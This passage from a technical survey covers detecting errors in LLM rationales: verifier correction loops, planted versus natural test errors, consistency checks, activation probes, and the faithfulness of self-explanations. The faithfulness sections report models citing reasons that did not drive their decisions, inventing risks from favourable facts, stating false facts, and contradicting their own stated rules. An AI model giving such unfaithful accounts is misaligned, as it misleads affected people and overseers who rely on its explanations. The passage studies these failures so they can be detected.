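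Many developers use a verifier to correct answers as well as to score them, so a false flag can make an answer worse. When told to fix a claim that was right, the model may refuse, weaken the claim until the verifier accepts it, or replace it with something false. The next table shows what happened to the distinct claims in the cardiology study.

| Outcome after correction | Real errors (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
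|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed about two thirds of the real errors, but it introduced errors into a fifth of the correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. The correction loop ended with no refuted claims in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the set-up. That is a poor measure of success, since the loop also stops when the verifier passes a rewritten claim that is still wrong.

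The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the errors (35%) and had left 26 original errors unfixed. Of the other six, three followed another edition and three were otherwise new.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the process reduced errors by roughly a factor of ten, from 284 to 32. But 284 is a number of claims, while 32 is the number of final answers with a real error, 1.7% of the total. When claims are counted both times, errors fell from 284 to 49, or by about a factor of six.

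Even that comparison leaves out the errors that the verifier accepted. If correction left the estimated 452 missed errors unchanged, the total number of errors fell from about 736 to about 500, a reduction of roughly a third. Because the interval around the miss rate is wide, the reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths. On the same estimate, there was roughly one missed error for every four of the 1,920 answers, so 1.7% is far too low an estimate of the share of final answers that were wrong.

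A safer design would show the doctor the refuted claim and the guideline passage, and leave the answer unchanged until someone has compared them. That way, a false flag could not put a new error into the answer.

### Planted and natural errors as test material

The cardiology study used natural errors, which a model makes on its own and which someone has to find before they can be studied. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives the usual reasons for planting errors instead: natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models, and are expensive to label. Researchers know where every planted error is, so they can measure recall for those errors directly. Farrow and colleagues, for example, planted medical errors and found that rubric scores often stayed the same when a dose changed.

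*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) describes an intermediate method in which researchers create conditions that make errors likely but let the model make them itself. The PsiloQA benchmark, for example, withholds the text a model needs to answer a question. As a result, it contains more errors caused by missing text than ordinary use would produce.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) compared methods that measure how close an answer is in meaning to the question. These methods picked out the false answer in 88% to 97% of pairs from HaluEval, a public collection of machine-generated errors, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs in which people had written plausible false answers. Guessing would give 50%. When a recent language model wrote false answers to the same questions, they were about as hard to detect as the human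 ones, so careful planting can remove much of this difference.

A detector may also learn to recognise the style of the program that planted the errors. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), a study of Russian and Kazakh texts, every false article in the artificial training set came from a language model and every true one from a person. The study tested whether detectors relied on this difference by having a language model rewrite true Russian articles without changing any facts. One detector flagged 35.2% of the originals and all of the rewritten versions. A second flagged 58.6% of the rewritten true articles and 89.3% of the false ones, so it was responding to content as well as style. Both did at least as well on a separate set of real articles as on the artificial test, which shows that a detector with this weakness can still score well on real text.

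The clearest comparison comes from *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to plant errors in peer reviews of scientific papers and trained Qwen3-32B to detect them. In a test where half of the reviews contained planted errors, the trained model had 95.6% precision and 84.6% recall, which implies that it flagged about 4% of the sound reviews.

Two experts also read 1,161 real reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found errors in 20. A model trained only on planted errors flagged all 20 but also flagged 252 other reviews, so its precision was 7.4%. The rarity of errors explains only part of the drop, because precision would still have been about 28% with the recall and false-flag rate from the planted test. The rest came from false flags, which rose from about 4% of sound reviews in the planted test to 22% in the real reviews.

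Part of that rise may come from how Lin and colleagues chose the reviews for the planted test. They kept only reviews that agreed with the committee's summary of the paper, and these may be easier to recognise as sound than ordinary reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training, found 17 of the 20 real errors with only three false flags. However, 20 errors are too few to measure recall precisely. People may also have written many of these reviews, so the mistakes in them may differ from those in a model's rationale.

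A verifier's measured recall also depends on the mix of error types in the test set. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of fabricated attributions and 40% of wrong thresholds. Its recall would be 65% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 50% on the mix in the cardiology study, which had 25 wrong thresholds and six fabricated attributions. Researchers can correct for this if they report recall separately for each type and know how common each type is in real answers.

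A verifier is best tested on both rationales with planted errors and unaltered rationales from the model in question. Researchers can plant hundreds of errors, such as changing 170 to 175, and check whether the verifier detects them. The unaltered rationales let them measure how often the verifier flags correct figures and how often the model's figures are wrong. They can't measure either rate on a set where they decided how many errors to plant.

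### What an evaluation has to report

Evaluators should first define what counts as an error. Older guideline editions changed the results in the cardiology study, and Kim and colleagues found that a different citation checker ranked first when they stopped counting real papers with wrong details as hallucinations. For a rationale that states a cut-off, evaluators should specify whether an outdated value, a correct value with the wrong source, and a value that nobody could find each count as errors.

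People need to label a sample of both accepted and flagged claims without seeing the verifier's verdict. Some evaluations instead have reviewers start from the verifier's output. In *HalluDetect* (2025), for instance, experts marked each detection right or wrong and added any missed errors. This is quicker, but reviewers who start with a list of detected errors may search less carefully for others.

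At least two people should label some of the same claims, and the evaluation should report how often they agreed. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a majority vote among the hired annotators settled the label for 81% of claims, and a researcher decided the rest. Annotators agreed less on claims where one of them had reported being unsure, so asking about uncertainty is an easy way to find claims that need a closer look.

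Researchers may label more claims from some groups than from others, as Masimov and colleagues did with disputed claims, as long as they record each group's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about harmful content online. If a labelling program makes more mistakes on some kinds of content, error rates from a sample chosen for convenience will be wrong for the whole collection.

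Researchers often need to check more accepted claims than they expect. If the true miss rate is about 3.2%, estimating it to within one percentage point requires roughly 1.96² × 0.032 × 0.968 / 0.01², or about 1,200 labelled claims. A sample of 100 with no errors would still be compatible with a miss rate of 3%.

**Correcting a reported error rate.** With good estimates of recall and false flags, a developer can estimate how many claims are really wrong from the share *q* that the verifier flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, which in the notation used above is

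estimated base rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the illustrative example, the verifier flags 7.25% of claims before rounding, and (0.0725 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) gives the right answer, 3%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the developer took *f* to be 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would drop to 1.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is weak, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero.

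A report of no errors can be the least informative result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an LLM judge that monitored automated customer transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula could recover the true defect rate from that zero without human labels.

The evaluation should also state the model version, the instructions and the date. In Kim and colleagues' tests, rewording the instructions alone changed the rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September under the same model name. At a base rate of 2%, an increase of that size would roughly double the number of flags to check by hand.

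## Detecting invention without a reference source

When a verifier finds no source that settles a claim, a developer can still examine the model that wrote it. The developer can have the model answer again and see whether the claim changes. If the model's weights are available, a program can also read the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Both methods estimate how likely the claim is to be wrong, but neither can confirm it, because neither checks it against a source.

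### Ten answers to one question

When asked the same question several times, a model will usually repeat a value it has learned well, but will often give a different value each time if it is guessing. Manakul, Liusie and Gales based SelfCheckGPT on this idea in 2023. Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that provide only text. Unlike running a verifier several times, it has the model write a new answer each time.

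A program first resends the original prompt to the model, perhaps ten times. The model has to choose its words with some randomness, or it will return nearly the same text every time, and agreement between the responses won't help detect invention. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next fragment.

For each claim in the original answer, the program then searches every new answer for a statement about the same quantity, population and source. The last step is to count how many new answers agree with the original claim.

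Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal applied it to hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* paper. A program puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so 170 beats per minute and an interval of 353 milliseconds between beats go in the same group. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the groups. It is 0 when all the answers agree and rises as they diverge. For longer texts, their method splits the answer into claims, writes questions that those claims would answer, and has the model answer each question several times.

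Suppose a rationale gives the ESC's cut-off as 175, and the model then answers the question ten more times. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes and uses natural logarithms.

| Ten new answers | Agreement with 175 | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 175 three times, 170 and 180 twice each, 190, 200 and 220 once each | 30% | 1.70 |
| 175 eight times, 170 twice | 80% | 0.50 |
| 175 ten times | 100% | 0 |

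The scattered values in the first row suggest that the model has learned roughly what a cut-off looks like and is filling in plausible digits. The second row suggests two competing values, perhaps from two editions of the guideline. In the third row, the model repeats the same wrong value every time, which points to a learned error or outdated knowledge. Ten correct answers of 170, matching a rationale that gives 170, would get the same scores, so consistency can't distinguish a repeated error from a correct value.

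Ten identical wrong answers needn't be rare. If a model gives 175 a probability of 5/6 and 170 a probability of 1/6, as in the earlier training example, all ten answers will be 175 about 16% of the time. If the model chooses the number in a single step, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of 175 from 83% to 96%, and the chance of ten identical wrong answers to 68%. The check can also flag a correct value. If the original rationale gave the correct 170, only about one in six new answers would match it at temperature 1.

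*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies such repeated mistakes, which it calls "self-consistent errors". Errors that vary from one answer to the next become much less frequent in larger models, but self-consistent errors stay as frequent or become more frequent. All four types of detector in the study had significant difficulty with them. Adding evidence from a second model's internal activations improved detection, because different models often repeat different mistakes. This method would help less with 175 if both models had learned it from the same older papers.

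### Comparing methods claim by claim

In a February 2026 study, Bouchard and colleagues tested several ways of measuring agreement between a model's answers to the same request, and compared scoring claims with scoring sentences. They used 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models each wrote an original answer and ten new ones for every request. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded each claim against Wikipedia.

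The simplest method, claim-response entailment, compares a claim *s* with each complete new answer *y*. A small entailment model estimates the probability that the answer supports the claim, and the program averages these probabilities:

confidence(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σ P(*yⱼ* entails *s*),

where *m* is the number of new answers. A graph-based method also extracts the claims in the new answers, links every claim to the answers that support it, and gives higher scores to claims near the centre of the resulting network. The question-based method follows the 2024 version of semantic entropy and asks the model about each claim separately.

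The next table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance) across the five models, using each method's best variant for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Graph-based | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |
| Best method for whole sentences | 0.652–0.716 | 0.573–0.670 |

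Claim-response entailment was never more than 0.01 behind the best method and needed the fewest extra model calls of the claim-level methods. With ten new answers, it takes 11 extra calls, compared with 31 for the graph-based method. Asking one question about each of 25 claims, with six answers per question, takes 176. Five new answers worked nearly as well as ten, and using five would reduce claim-response entailment to six extra calls.

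The poor result for separate questions may not apply to cut-offs. Bouchard and colleagues use the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. A model asked for her profession can answer "comedian" or "writer", which are also correct, so its answers vary although the claim is true. A question about the ESC's current cut-off has only one right answer, so varying answers are a better sign of invention. The main results are grouped by model and dataset, not by type of claim, so they can't confirm this.

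Answers that don't mention a claim also lower its average entailment score. If three of ten new answers repeat the cut-off of 175, two give another value and five mention no cut-off, ideal entailment scores would average 0.3. Scoring answers only on whether they avoid contradicting the claim would give 0.8. Entailment did better than non-contradiction in all ten combinations of model and dataset, so details that a model leaves out of its other answers seem more likely to be wrong.

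Entailment models often fail to detect small changes in a number, so once the program has paired two claims about a cut-off, ordinary code should compare their values and signs.

The scores also work better for ranking claims than as probabilities. Among claims with a score of 0.7, the share that is right may be well above or below 70%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) shows how to set a threshold with a known rate of false alarms. The method compares a new question's uncertainty score with the scores of questions the model answered correctly. If four of 99 such questions have a score at least as high, the new question gets a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 99), or 0.05. The method calculates a p-value for each of several uncertainty scores and applies a stricter limit because it makes several comparisons.

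This guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, and it limits false alarms but not missed errors. The scores the method combines all measure variation among answers, so even together they can't detect the error when ten answers give the same wrong cut-off.

A program that has only the question and one answer can't measure variation between answers. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to judge such pairs by writing its own weighted criteria. In the paper's example, the model rejects the claim that Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics because it has learned that they took place in St. Moritz. That works when the model has learned the correct fact, but a model that had learned the older cut-off would accept 175.

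### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a model's activations. For each token, every layer of the network produces a vector **h**. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)).

Training fits the weights **w** and the constant *b* to labeled examples. The trained probe adds almost no computation and can flag a detail as the model writes it.

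In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and quantities. They asked five open models for detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the specifics, searched the web for each one and labelled it supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted both of the last two labels as hallucinated, so the training data probably includes some true but obscure details labelled as inventions.

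The team had a person check 50 labels by searching independently, and that person agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labelling process caught 729 of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Often only one token of a detail is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. The researchers therefore scored each detail by its highest-scoring token and gradually shifted the training towards that score. They also tried a stronger probe that adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's earlier layers. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B and the share of errors the stronger probe caught when it flagged 10% of correct items.

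| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught by probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, detailed factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72.3% |
| HealthBench, medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 94.9% |
| MATH, mathematical solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 64.8% |

The HealthBench result is encouraging because the probes were not trained on those questions. But the same labelling process produced both the training labels and the HealthBench answer key, so a probe could be marked correct for reproducing that process's mistakes. Asking the models whether a sentence of theirs contained a hallucination worked much less well on long answers, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68.

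Adapters can change what the model writes. Without a safeguard, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising departures from the original model's output restored it to 71.2%, with almost no loss in detection.

Obeso and colleagues broke down one model's results by type of detail, using automatic tags that include dates, plain numbers and percentages. Performance was broadly similar for every type with at least 200 examples. The breakdown doesn't separate thresholds or doses, and it doesn't show whether the probe catches a value that is only slightly wrong. That is doubtful, because Claude's labelling instructions were to look for clear fabrications and not for "errors due to small technicalities". If Claude accepted details like 175 in place of 170, the probe would have learned to accept them too.

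### How well probes transfer

Obeso and colleagues also tested each model's probe on text written by the other four models. AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probe therefore doesn't depend much on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, and an open model might be able to check text from a commercial one. Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones, with an AUROC about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers.

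*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports larger failures. Probes trained on other datasets were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and probes trained on different tasks mostly could not. The drop was largest for long answers. Retraining on the new data restored good performance, so the activations still contain the information, but in a different form.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that most of the usable signal is the difference between the average activations of sound and hallucinated text. On matched pairs of examples, the signal gives an AUROC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the difference learned from those pairs to text that models had generated, AUROC fell to 0.477, about chance. A developer who trained a probe on planted errors would therefore need to test it on natural ones before using it.

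*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate observer model to read answers based on a supplied passage, and averages the observer's activations over the whole answer. This design suits judging an answer as a whole. If a long rationale contains a single wrong cut-off, averaging could dilute the signal, and the probe wouldn't show which figure was suspect.

### A formal limit on automated detection

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any program could learn to detect hallucinations from examples of true statements alone. Their proof treats each possible world as the set of statements that are true in it. The detector has a list of candidate worlds but is not told which one is the real world, *K*. It receives the statements in *K* one by one and can test whether any statement belongs to a candidate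 world or to *G*, the set of statements the model produces. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. The detector succeeds if its verdict stays correct after some finite number of steps.

By the main theorem, such a detector exists exactly when a program could identify the real candidate world from the same examples. Angluin showed earlier that this is possible only for limited kinds of lists. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with sets of multiples, but detection is possible there because the smallest number in the real set eventually appears and identifies the set.

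Another constructed example shows the problem. Number all the statements, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first *n* are, for some unknown *n*. The model produces every statement. If the detector repeatedly receives only statement 1 as an example of a true statement, it must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since statement 1 may be the only true one. Then statement 2 is added to the examples, and after enough repetitions the detector must report hallucination again. If this continues forever, every statement is true, but the detector has wrongly flagged the model infinitely often.

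Labelled errors solve this problem. A second theorem covers a detector that eventually sees every statement correctly labelled as true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once the model produces a statement labelled false. True examples alone can never rule out a larger world that contains them all, so ruling one out takes a false example. If only the first *n* statements are true, the label on statement *n* + 1 is enough.

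The assumptions limit how far this result applies to a cut-off in a rationale. The theorems concern whether a model ever hallucinates, not whether a particular sentence is wrong, and they ignore prompts and allow unlimited time. They also assume that every label is correct, whereas the labels used to train real probes contain many mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough. The negative result also does not apply to a verifier that can look up the guideline, because the guideline shows that the cut-off of 175 is wrong.

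### Deciding which claims to check first

Uncertainty scores and probes are most useful for deciding which claims to check when time is limited. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 72% of claims were correct, and keeping only the half with the highest consistency scores raised this to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, the lower-scoring half would therefore contain about 23 of the 28 errors, compared with the 14 expected in a randomly chosen half.

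Deleting the lower half would be a mistake, since about 27 of its 50 claims are correct. The shortened answer would also look more certain while still containing five errors, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers might rely on it too much. Automatic refusal also loses correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever a probe score passed 0.5, its wrong answers to 100 short factual questions fell from about 55 to 10, but its correct answers fell from about 21 to 10.

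A probe can also make checking more efficient when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the details in a set of rationales are wrong, and the probe flags 71.2% of the wrong details and 10% of the correct ones, as it did on HealthBench. About 27% of the flagged details will then be wrong. That is too low to justify rejecting flagged details automatically, but a checker who reviews them would find errors about five times as often as by choosing details at random.

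Such a ranking would put even a wrong cut-off near the bottom of the list if the model repeated it ten times. Reviewers should therefore look up any figure that decides the answer, whatever its score, and also check a random sample of the high-confidence claims. If they find no source for a decisive figure, they should keep it marked "unverifiable", however often the model repeats it.

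## Correct figures that were not the model's reason

Suppose a model rejects a loan application from someone whose debt payments take up 43% of income, and its rationale reads "rejected because the debt ratio exceeds 40%". A verifier can confirm the 43% from the application and check the lender's written policy to see whether 40% is a recognised limit. But even a verifier that made no mistakes could not tell from these documents whether the limit drove the decision. That requires evidence about the model itself, such as its decisions on altered versions of the application.

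### Four combinations of fact and reason

To test the second claim, the lender could rerun the application with debt ratios from 20% to 60% and change nothing else. The table shows four possible results for this constructed case.

| Limit in the lender's policy | Decisions when only the ratio changes | Is the figure correct? | Is the reason faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Accepts up to 40%, rejects above | Yes | Yes |
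| 40% | Rejects at every ratio, because of a recent missed payment | Yes | No |
| 45% | Accepts up to 40%, rejects above | No | Yes |
| 45% | Rejects at every ratio, because of a recent missed payment | No | No |

A rationale can harm an applicant even when its figure is correct. If it cites the applicant's debt but the model rejected the application because of a missed payment, an applicant who believes the rationale may spend a year paying off debt, apply again and be rejected for the same missed payment.

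A wrong figure that the model relied on is more useful than a correct one that it didn't, because it exposes the mistake that led to the decision. The pacemaker rationale may be an example. If the model really compared the patient's 172 with a cut-off of 175, correcting the cut-off to 170 should also correct the conclusion.

The reruns could also give a mixed result. If the model accepts ratios up to 35% and rejects everything above, the debt ratio was a reason for the rejection but the 40% limit was not.

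### Narratives written from feature attributions

Many rationales describe another program's decision. Developers often begin with feature attributions, which score how much each input moved a prediction. The most widely used method, SHAP, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

Suppose a program predicts a 20% risk of default for a typical applicant. A high debt ratio alone raises the predicted risk to 50%, a missed payment alone raises it to 60%, and both together raise it to 70%. The high ratio adds 30 points without the missed payment and 10 points with it, so its SHAP score is the average, 20 points. The missed payment adds 40 points without the high ratio and 20 points with it, so its score is 30 points. The two scores add up to the full 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

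A language model can then turn such scores into a narrative for the applicant. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on this task. They trained programs on public data about borrowers, employees, school pupils and law students, and chose 100 adverse decisions, such as denied loans, from each dataset. The programs never received protected attributes such as sex, age or health.

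Each language model received the person's details, the predicted risk and the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. Another model then extracted what each narrative stated about those inputs, and the researchers compared these statements with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

| Model | Values correct | Direction of effect correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
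| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Checking only the values would have found few problems, even with the two small models, which got the direction of an effect wrong about a quarter of the time. In 86% of all direction errors, the model cited an input that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision.

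Some of these errors followed common expectations. In the employee data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the person's favour. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

Other errors occurred when nothing in the prompt seemed to support the adverse outcome. The researchers assigned pupils to remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, so a pupil could be assigned to one even when the most important inputs had all lowered the risk. This happened in 33% of the school cases. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then invented a reason by presenting favourable inputs as risks. For example, rationales for pupils who had never failed a class said that their record showed past challenges.

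GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had "limited external offers" and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence. This claim was false, and it was also unfaithful because the model could not have relied on a shortage that did not exist.

GPT-4o-mini also cited correct facts as reasons for predictions that had not depended on them. It told some pupils that their poor health could affect their performance at school, although the program had not used health and the prompt included this information. When the researchers relabelled pupils in good health as having bad health, GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 44% of their narratives, up from 2%. The program's predictions had not changed, so the additional mentions came from the language model's own association between health and school performance.

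By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told one borrower that the main obstacle was the requested loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The 48-month figure was correct, and the loan term had the largest SHAP score.

The two most accurate models made few errors, so the results for the smaller ones are weak evidence about current frontier models. The researchers also used only one prompt template and generated each narrative once. Their models at least had the scores, whereas *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that when language models had to rank the inputs of a credit-risk program without seeing its attributions, their rankings only partly matched the program's.

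### Changing inputs and comparing the effects with the explanation

When a language model explains its own answer, a tester can change part of the question and see whether the answer changes. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used this test to measure faithfulness in *Walk the Talk?*. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the facts in a question and writes versions that change or remove one fact at a time. The tested model then answers each version 50 times.

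The effect of a fact is the average, over its altered versions, of

D = Σ *P*′(*y*) log(*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)),

where *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after the change. If a model rejects an applicant 90% of the time with a debt ratio of 43% and 50% of the time with a ratio of 30%, D is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If the ratio makes no difference, D is 0.

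The researchers also measure how often the model's explanations cite each fact as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the facts' effects. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the facts that matter, and negative if it tends to cite those that don't. The researchers fit one statistical model to all the questions together to get steadier estimates from small samples.

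They tested three models, all now several generations old, on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows faithfulness with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social stereotypes | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

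The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but one medical question shows how a correct figure can mislead. In it, a 19-year-old woman has collapsed and has a blood pressure of 88/55 and a pulse of 55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited these vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07 on its answer, and never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. A grounding check would have passed the blood pressure because it was in the question.

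In the medical test, the researchers removed facts but did not vary numbers, because they could not say how a small change in a clinical value should affect the decision. This is less of a problem when a rationale states a limit. If the limit is 40%, the rationale implies that the decision will change there, so a tester knows which values to try.

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 62 models by inserting a word into a question and recording whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation included the word. An earlier version of the test counted only how many of the influential words a model mentioned, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between influence and mention, which falls when a model also mentions words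 that made no difference.

Larger models scored higher. But many of the differences between models trained to follow instructions and models imitating human explanations came from the length of their explanations, since longer ones include more of both kinds of word. Similarly, a rationale that lists ten figures is more likely to include the real reason than one that lists two, but it doesn't show the reader which figure that is.

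Newer work builds on these tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an inserted detail if and only if the detail changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to propose an edit to the input that would change their decision. Larger models more often proposed edits that worked. Prompts that guided the models with rationales made the edits more like human reasoning but less likely to change the decision.

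*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests that edit a prompt and check whether the answer changes are poorly suited to language models, because the same prompt can produce different answers and even removing a comma can change the output. Repeating each version many times, as Matton and colleagues did, accounts for the randomness. A tester should also make some edits that shouldn't matter and measure how often the answer changes anyway.

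Explanations that are not fully faithful can still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), they helped people and LLM judges predict how a model would answer altered questions, although how much they helped depended on the type of alteration.

### Models that state a limit and then ignore it

An experiment with coloured drawings comes closest to the loan example. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) coloured between 0% and 100% of the area of outline drawings. They asked five models that can process images what share of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour, and what colour the drawn object was. A model that sets the limit at 50% should call an apple that is 40% red "white".

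GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a usual colour. One response set a threshold of 50% and described an apple as mostly white, but still gave the answer "red". The model could estimate the coloured share accurately when prompted, so poor perception doesn't explain the contradictions.

The models followed their rules more often with plain shapes, which have no usual colour, than with familiar objects. At matched amounts of visible colour, the difference was about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the other four models. Knowledge of an object's usual colour apparently overrode the stated limit. The limits also changed with the amount of colour in the drawing. Qwen3.5-9B's average limit for familiar objects rose from 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when colour filled it.

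Nemitz and colleagues conclude that people, unlike models, follow their stated rules, but the human results are less clear. The 173 participants gave average limits of 60% or 52%, depending on when they answered the question, but switched at about 33% and 26%. The researchers attribute this gap to people overestimating coloured areas. The earlier work they cite found overestimates of 10% to 20%, which seems too small to explain the whole gap. People did, however, treat familiar objects and plain shapes alike.

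Models can also fail to apply a limit that someone else sets. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models received the probability that an answer was right and the minimum probability at which to give it. When the minimum rose by 0.40, the probability at which OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 started answering rose by only 0.07 to 0.31. The experiment can't separate a failure to apply the limit from other causes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's effective limit from its choices and compares it with the one in the instructions. A lender could use the same approach to find a loan model's effective limit.

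A figure can match a limit in the prompt because the model copied it. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) describes models that reviewed code and reported a probability with each decision. In one set of clear cases, Mistral's model reported exactly the rejection limit in 37 of 80 reviews when the prompt contained that limit, and in none of 80 when it did not. It rejected the code in all 37, as the instructions required at that value. A reader would probably assume that the model had estimated the probability first and then compared it with the limit. Grok and GPT/Codex never copied the limit in these cases.

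### Asking a model which inputs matter

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of how financial inputs affect a prediction with the SHAP scores of the models' actual predictions. Four small open models estimated the chance that a company would go bankrupt, a borrower would repay or a finance worker's licence would expire. The researchers then named each input without giving a value, and asked the models whether its effect on the task would be positive, neutral or negative.

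To get a comparable label from SHAP, the researchers correlated each input's values with its scores over 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything between as neutral. Averaged over the three tasks, agreement ranged from 25.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 50.0% for Gemma-2-9B. Random choice among three labels would give 33%. When the models were also asked for a brief explanation, agreement ranged from 29.4% to 57.2%.

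These figures are weak evidence about rationales for individual decisions. The question concerned an input's general impact on the task, so a model could reasonably have described how debt affects repayment in the real world instead of how debt affected its own estimates. The models also performed poorly on the tasks, with average AUROCs between 0.526 and 0.637. And a single correlation can miss a threshold or a curved relationship. If both very low and very high values of an input raise the predicted risk, its SHAP label could be neutral.

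*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) avoids the comparison with SHAP by checking a model's explanations against each other. Each model decided whether two records described the same thing, scored the importance of the inputs, and proposed a change that would reverse its decision. The two explanations agreed poorly for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 but better for Claude 4.6. Poor agreement suggests that at least one explanation is unreliable, though explanations that agree may not both be faithful.

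### When the attributions are the weak evidence

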